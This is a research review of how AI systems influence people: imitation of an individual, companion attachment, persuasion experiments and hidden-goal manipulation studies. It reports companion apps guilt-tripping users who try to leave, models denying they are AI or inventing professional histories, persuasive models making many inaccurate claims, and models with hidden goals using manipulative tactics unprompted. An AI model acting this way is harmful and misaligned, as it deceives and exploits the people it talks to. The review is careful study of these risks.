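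In one round, the system and a friend of Wellyanto's both imitated him, and interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 games. In another, the real Wellyanto played against the system, and interrogators chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, since a fair coin gives at least 7 heads in 10 tosses about 17% of the time and at least 13 in 20 about 13% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the system imitates him better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell it from him. It also had only one subject, who was answering two chats at once when he played against the system.

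The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. The system had picked up Wellyanto's style but overdid it, using too many emojis and writing "Yo bruh" three times in one chat. When an interrogator called it incompetent, it didn't push back, though Wellyanto would have. One friend recognised the real Wellyanto because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but didn't take up the reference. Even so, when the researchers asked the 20 friends directly, only 6 said they had suspected an AI.

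Imitating how a person sounds is also different from predicting what they think, and digital twins predict individual survey answers poorly. But a stranger wouldn't notice most of the system's mistakes, and the materials for building one are becoming easier to get. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. The people who exchange messages with that user have no say in this, just as the 2,949 people in Wellyanto's archive had not agreed to be in it.

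### From seeming human to exploiting people

Passing the Turing test does not show that a model understands people, or that understanding people would enable it to exploit them.

Jones and Bergen go a little too far when they argue that a model might fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. If slang settled half the games in the model's favour and interrogators guessed in the rest, the model would win 75% of games without any insight into the people it was talking to. It would still have to answer unexpected questions sensibly, or the interrogators would stop guessing. So passing requires a working knowledge of how conversations go and what people expect from each other. It doesn't take much knowledge of the individual interrogator, since the models in these experiments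 used one persona for everybody.

A system that passes as human can't necessarily exploit people, who can believe that a stranger is human and still refuse to send him money. To exploit someone, the system has to get them to act against their own interests, which requires an aim, some idea of what they want or fear, and usually time. An interrogator in a Turing test only has to report a guess, and loses nothing by being wrong.

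In one respect, though, the test makes deception harder than it is in ordinary life, because interrogators know that one of the witnesses is a machine and are trying to catch it. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are who they claim to be. A model that can fool suspicious interrogators will probably fool unsuspecting people easily, which removes one obstacle for anyone running a romance scam. Passing as human does not establish how much the model can influence people, so experiments have to measure that directly.

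Some kinds of exploitation do not require a program to pass as human. Many people confide in programs they know are not human, and that kind of attachment can be exploited too.

### Attachment to a known machine

Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to cope independently. Julian De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that users of AI companions show all four.

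The best evidence on how this develops comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about its feelings and claimed experiences of its own. Each participant got one version at random. Half discussed personal matters and the rest discussed politics.

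In the first session, participants rated the warm versions, which sought a relationship, 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold versions, which avoided one. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, as people tired slightly of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Participants were on average 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this separation distress rose faster over the month than it did with the cold versions. Participants who had talked to warm versions were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

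The result is often, and fairly, summed up as liking that fades while wanting grows, though some details complicate this. Most of the increase in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants' feeling that the model understood them, another sign of attachment, declined over the month. Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. Random variation in ratings alone would make some people fit that description, so the comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fitted the description. For warm versions combined with personal conversations, it was one more for every 11.

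Four weeks of this did not measurably improve participants' emotional health or reduce their loneliness. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the study, Gausen says that relationships with AI lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment. The paper reports only that people with more separation distress also wanted more AI companionship, a correlation that doesn't establish such a loop.

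Two smaller studies looked at people who used AI for emotional purposes, either by choice or because researchers encouraged them to. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) encouraged 89 people to use commercial chatbots this way for five weeks, and their attachment rose by 33 percentage points. The rise was far larger than in the British experiment, but these participants had been asked to seek emotional interaction, so the figure doesn't show how much the chatbots' own behaviour contributed.

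*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) followed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The relationships tended to begin with needs that other people weren't meeting, and deepened because the companion was always available and required little in return. They often ended when the companion lost continuity or came to seem inadequate, though some people later went back. Participants described comfort, sometimes alongside professional treatment, but also over-attachment and an altered sense of reality. Safety restrictions that interrupted the relationship also upset them. A company that wants to protect such users therefore has to consider how it withdraws a companion as well as how it builds one.

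### Apps that don't want you to leave

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so most of them gain when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and classified the replies.

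They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for wellbeing, had none, which shows that a companion app can work without such replies. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

The most common type, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", so it seems harsh to call every instance manipulation. Replies in which companions claimed to exist only for the user, or described grabbing the user by the arm, are harder to defend. They use guilt or politeness to override the user's stated decision to leave, so they exploit a weakness even though nothing about them is hidden. The audit shows that the replies appear within minutes of meeting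 a new user, but it can't show whether the companies designed them or the models learned them from romantic fiction or from rewards for longer chats.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, makes the effect sound larger than about 80 extra seconds, but an app can use these tactics every day.

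People stayed out of curiosity after the unfinished remark and wrote back out of anger after the other tactics, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 participants who replied after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% did so politely or softened their reply. One reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". In a further experiment, the needy and coercive messages made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so a company that uses these tactics may lose users in the long run.

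### Will a model admit that it is an AI?

Someone who suspects they are talking to a machine can ask. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond, using 20 questions written by the researchers and 35 sets of instructions. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, instead used 3,152 questions in five languages from real people who had imagined themselves in situations such as a customer service chat or a dating app conversation.

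Only 31% of these people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call or avoided the subject. They were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real person.

Even when asked directly, models often did not disclose that they were AIs. Among 17 text models, the share of answers that clearly admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. GPT-5.1 reached 86% and the older GPT-4o 13%. For six speech models, the share ranged from 10% to 57%. The benchmark counts evasive answers, as well as lies, as failures to disclose. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model, so a model that is honest when asked "Are you a bot?" may dodge the same question when it is worded differently.

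Whether a model admits to being AI also depends on its instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models which readily admit it under neutral instructions can become much less likely to do so when told to act as a professional. When asked how they had acquired their knowledge, some described medical school and surgical training. In *RealityTest*, the best models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. Adding an instruction never to say that they were AI cut the rate to between 3% and 27%. Some laws now require disclosure, but a scammer can add such an instruction in a few seconds. Users can therefore believe a chatbot that says it is AI, but a denial is very weak evidence that they are talking to a person.

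## Persuasion: how far a conversation with AI changes minds and actions

People who know they are talking to a machine can still find its arguments convincing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. The model told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human, and it changed both groups' opinions by the same amount. Persuasion is acceptable in itself, since it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. But the result means that disclosing that a chatbot is an AI does not limit how much it can change people's minds.

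### How researchers measure persuasion

In most of these experiments, participants, usually paid online survey-takers, rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a chat with a model that tries to persuade them or to a chat about something neutral, such as recycling. Afterwards they rate the statement again.

Suppose the statement is that bus travel should be free for everyone under 25, and both groups start with an average rating of 48. After the chats, the persuasion group averages 59 and the neutral group 50, so the effect is 59 − 50 = 9 percentage points. The persuasion group's rating rose by 11, but the effect excludes the 2-point rise that also occurred in the neutral group, perhaps because answering the question once had made people think about it. People were assigned to the chats at random, so the groups should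 differ in little else.

An effect of 9 points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or a fifth of them by 45 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, percentage points instead measure the difference between the two groups in the share of people who did it.

### What makes a model persuasive

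*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political topics with adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The average shift was 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start and so had more room to move.

Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. The paper's figure of 76,977 is the sum of the participants in three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so anyone who took part in two experiments would count twice. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, puts the number at more than 42,000 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). His figure probably counts each person once.

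The experimenters varied the models' size, post-training and instructions. They also used another model to check the factual claims in the conversations, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | +1.6 pp | Higher, if post-training stays the same |
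| A later version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Picking each reply for its predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp, possibly chance | +4.9 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp | −10 to −16 pp in the most persuasive models |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training made more difference. The two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

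The third row describes a method that needs few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would persuade the reader. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the earlier version of GPT-4o. A group can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a large company's model or following its rules.

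The eight kinds of instruction included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and asking sympathetic questions about their experience. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best. With that instruction, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of checkable claims, which the researchers call information density, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between set-ups.

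A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), gave the same instruction to use information to four newer models in the United States and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-4.1 persuaded 12.7% of people with it and 17.1% without it. Telling a model to use information evidently does not reliably make it more persuasive, even if conversations full of claims tend to persuade.

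### Facts, false claims and personal details

The table also shows that most of the changes that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It made 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. In a nine-minute conversation, that is one claim every 25 seconds, and six or seven inaccurate claims. Hardly anyone could inspect and reject reasons at that speed in practice, even though it is possible in principle.

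The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and persuaded no better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models make false claims because they have to keep producing facts and eventually run out of reliable ones. If that is right, better access to good sources could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

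Personal information made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave models people's starting opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target voters, many people have feared that political persuasion would work by tailoring each message to a psychological profile. The small effect fits the poor record of digital twins, since a model that can't predict how someone differs from similar people can do little to tailor its message to that person.

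Adapting to people may still make a model more persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. In a conversation, a person can raise the objection that matters to them, and the model can answer it without having a profile of them. But conversations are also longer and contain more information, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from answering objections.

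### Elections and campaign advertisements

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, applied the method to election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon's summary in *Nature*, the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and relevant facts and evidence again accounted for most of the persuasion. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those that argued for left-wing ones.

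The comparison with advertisements was indirect, because their figures came from earlier experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le made a direct comparison for immigration. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9, but the researchers had to adjust the video's figure from an earlier experiment. Claude models persuaded the most people and Grok the fewest.

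In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues a year earlier, chatbots had done no better than advertisements. The newer models may be better, but they also wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, more than twice as many as the earlier chatbots. A chatbot that holds someone's attention for several minutes has an advantage over a short video, regardless of how good its arguments are.

### AI against skilled people

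A video can't answer questions, so a skilled human persuader is a fairer comparison for AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid five groups of people to argue for British policies in text chats and compared them with leading models. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
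|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they thought they could argue for best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet no online worker, tournament performer or debater, before or after coaching, had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

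For the coaching, the researchers let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. A debater could reread her old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which chance could explain. (The two leads in the table, 4.6 and 4.1 points, use different averages for the AI. Measured within each experiment, its lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.)

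Limiting the AI to human length and speed closed the gap between it and the coached debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the AI's lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under 2 points either way, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

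This strongly supports the idea that AI persuades by making many claims, but does not prove it, because the limit on length and speed reduced the number of claims but also made participants feel less understood and enjoy the chat less. The finding is also troubling. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had read.

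The result also depends on the debaters having to type. A reply of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The software stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, and they were arguing with strangers. A doctor who has known a patient for years, or a friend talking in person, might do much better against an AI than a champion debater did in a chat window.

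### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on an opinion scale without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade them to give away money. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

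The claim that AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers comes from this result. It is true of the increase in donations over a neutral chat, but not of the total. For example, if people gave 40p after a neutral chat, the canvassers would have raised about 47p per person and the AI about 61p. The difference is still large, and the canvassers were raising money for a charity they knew well.

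Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found similar results for political actions in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, but also different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that the newer models were more persuasive.

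Some of what the models did went beyond persuasion in the narrow sense. The researchers had told them to hide that they were trying to persuade anyone, and some instructions were to play on people's anticipated regret or lead them through a series of small commitments.

### Why changing minds and getting action are different

Unexpectedly, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most in the petition experiments did not get the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effect on support for the petition and effect on signing was 0.05, or practically zero. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

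One reason is that information changed opinions but gave no advantage in getting signatures. In the first experiment, models that concentrated on facts about the issue changed support for the petition almost three times as much as models with other instructions, but got about the same number of signatures. In the second, the factual strategy was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose from all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

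Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the change in opinion was among people who didn't already support a petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did. For example, someone who thinks protecting trees is unimportant may learn a few facts from the conversation and become less dismissive, but not enough to sign a petition. Her neighbour has always loved trees, so the conversation can hardly increase his support, but he may sign because nobody has asked him before.

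The missing correlation is weaker evidence than these explanations. With only 15 combinations, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a result near zero, and the eight strategies differed too little in their effect on signing to reveal much of a pattern. The experiments do establish that a study of opinions can't replace a study of behaviour. A campaign that wants its supporters to turn out needs different conversations from one that wants to convert its opponents, and most research on AI persuasion has measured only conversion.

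### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can help people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to the edge of its least convinced third.

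AI models are well suited to countering conspiracy theories because they can supply many facts and keep answering questions. A man may believe that the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to be waving in the photographs. His family can tell him that this is silly, but few of them will know that the flag hung from a horizontal rod. A model can explain the rod, then the shadows, then the missing stars, for as long as he has questions. This is persuasion in the best sense because he can check each answer.

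However, Costello and colleagues showed in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that dialogues might strengthen the beliefs of people who resist them, and that treating people as gullible can provoke such resistance. Even with an average reduction in belief across nine trials, some people could have become more convinced. Wardle, Brown and Scales also warn that collecting large numbers of transcripts puts privacy at risk.

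### What it costs to change a vote

A chatbot can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Simon argues that persuading people is the easy part, and that the difficulty of getting their attention will limit AI's influence. In the contest with debaters, a typical conversation took 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Voters with little interest in politics have no such incentive to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

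Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of changing one person's opinion by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the share of people whose opinion would change as a result. In their first experiment, a video and a chatbot had each raised support by about 5 percentage points when the researchers asked again five weeks later. They then looked up the price of YouTube advertisements and tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

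| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Chatbot, through social media advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through social media advertisements without payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |

These figures are the basis for the common claim, reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, that AI persuades voters for $48 to $75 each, compared with $100 by traditional means. The third column shows how much the figures depend on one assumption. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain. They used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost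 of advertising to about $7 per voter, far less than the cost of using a chatbot.

The estimate doesn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. This is partly justified, because the costs include only people who wrote to the chatbot. But the people who came from social media were less engaged than the paid participants, so the real effect was probably smaller than 5 points. If it also shrank to 14% of that size, each persuaded voter would cost roughly $340 to $530. Newer models have a larger effect than those in the estimate, but not nearly large enough to offset such a reduction. The estimate shows that AI persuasion could be affordable, but not that it is cheaper than advertising.

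Volunteers were also scarce. Of the 8,253 people who saw the social media advertisement with the $1 offer, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 votes, optimistically assuming that the full effect held. The experts' median guess was that a month of YouTube advertisements would change nearly 300,000 votes.

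### Effects fade, and opponents reply

Much of the effect of a conversation disappears within weeks. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their contest after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations also faded. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more of it to Save the Children than the neutral group did.

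Some of the effect lasted, which suggests that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. For a political campaign, though, a conversation in spring would have little effect by autumn. Fading matters less when the goal is a single action, such as signing a petition or voting, because the action still counts if the person later loses enthusiasm or regrets it.

A campaign's opponents can also use the same models. If two parties reach the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out. It won't if one side can afford better models or reach more people, though cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even when both sides have equal access, the companies that supply the models gain influence because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

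### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Those companies also already have people's attention, since people talk to their chatbots every day. A company could instruct its model to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built assistant. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

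The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers also asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

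The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects with everyday questions about work and money, and most political subjects would come up less often. In ordinary use of Claude in late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations were about elections or voting.

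The rarity of the hidden arguments only partly explains their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the people who received them moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. These people also read little about basic income, about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old when theirs was measured.

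This is the best evidence so far for Simon's view, and it counters the most worrying version of the opposing view, that a company could change the opinions of millions by editing a few lines of instructions. But the study covered only one policy and a deliberately cautious assistant that raised the subject at most once per conversation. The researchers also did not try to train a model to be more persuasive, as a company could. Even a very small shift in opinion could decide a close election.

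However, a bolder assistant would be easier to detect. Participants who used the cautious one already rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than others rated the ordinary version. They were also less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the other participants.

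## Manipulation: hidden aims and deceptive tactics in AI conversations

The assistant that brought up basic income in everyday chats for eight weeks hid its aim from the people using it. By most definitions it was trying to manipulate them, yet the researchers measured its effect on the same scale as the effect of an open argument. Suppose one saver learns from a chatbot that a riskier pension fund has lower fees than she had thought, while another hears that everyone sensible of his age has already switched and that places are running out. If each moves ten points towards the fund, the scale would record the same effect for both.

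A study of manipulation has to examine both what the model did and what effect it had. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how often those tactics succeed. A model could have high propensity and low efficacy, like a salesman whose pressure puts customers off, or the reverse.

### Nine experiments in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an attempt to measure both. They ran nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

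The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of about equal size. One group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another group talked to the same model, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The control group turned over information cards on a screen instead of talking to a model. The cards favoured one side just as the model did, so the experiments compare having a slanted conversation with reading slanted information.

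| Subject | What people decided | Action that cost nothing | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split 1,000 pounds or dollars (100,000 rupees in India) between a steady fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Staking an extra bonus on the chosen split |
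| Health | Which of two supplements to take for sleep, digestion or inflammation | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all inventions, but participants didn't find this out until the end.

People rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If they began on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ended on the model's side, the researchers counted a belief flip. If they began on the model's side, or at exactly 50, and moved further in the model's direction, the researchers counted belief strengthening. When a model argues for a policy, a move from 49 to 51 is therefore a flip, while a move from 10 to 45 counts as neither. The scores measure how many people flipped or strengthened their beliefs, not how far they moved, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts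 in the persuasion experiments.

### What the instruction to manipulate changed

The model often had more effect than the cards, though not in health. The table shows where the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthening | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards, and the instruction to manipulate helped | The chat without the instruction did worse than the cards |
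| Belief flips | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Only the chat with the instruction beat the cards |
| Action that cost nothing | Both chats beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Action that cost money | No clear difference | Both chats beat the cards | No clear difference |

In public policy, telling the model to manipulate made no detectable difference to any outcome. In finance it helped with belief strengthening only.

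Akbulut and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results in health. Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards used as the control were also unusually effective, which would make the model look weaker by comparison. They may have worked well because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards were presented as analysts' opinions.

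A bigger problem is that the control group was given cards instead of a conversation. The persuasion experiments showed that a conversation changes minds more than a written message does, even without manipulation, so the conversation itself could explain some or all of Gemini's lead over the cards. A fourth group, talking to a model that openly stated its goal and gave honest reasons, would have shown how much the hidden goal and the tactics added.

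Results also varied by country. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US were often indistinguishable. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to donate. But these tests pooled the groups within each country, so they measure how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI contributed. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions anyway, and they were considering different policies, such as farm subsidies. The results do support Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that a result from one country may not hold in another.

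### Counting tactics doesn't measure influence

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal.

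The lower figure is a share of replies, so the share of conversations containing a manipulative tactic is probably higher. Every conversation had at least five replies. If the tactics were scattered at random, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% when the model was instructed to manipulate. Real tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both percentages. Still, a model with a hidden goal sometimes uses manipulative tactics without being asked to.

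Yet the policy conversations with over three times the rate of manipulative replies didn't change more minds. People exposed to appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to end up agreeing with the model, while those exposed to attacks on other groups, or to attempts to make them distrust their surroundings, were more likely to. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the guilt didn't cause the failure to persuade.

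*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive that served the system's owner, such as pushing risky investments or making lonely people depend on it. In others, the hidden incentive was meant to benefit the user, or there was none. Whenever the model had a hidden incentive, it also received three random manipulative tactics. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

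The researchers then scored all the conversations with automated detectors from earlier research, which look for deception and unethical strategies, among other things. Eight of the nine scores had practically no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

The detectors may still find manipulation, because the comparison included conversations without a hidden incentive and counted movement in either direction. If honest advice moves people about as far as manipulative advice, even a perfect detector's scores would not correlate with how far people moved. People also find manipulation hard to detect. Two trained annotators labelled the tactic in 98 of the model's replies and chose the same label for 55% of them.

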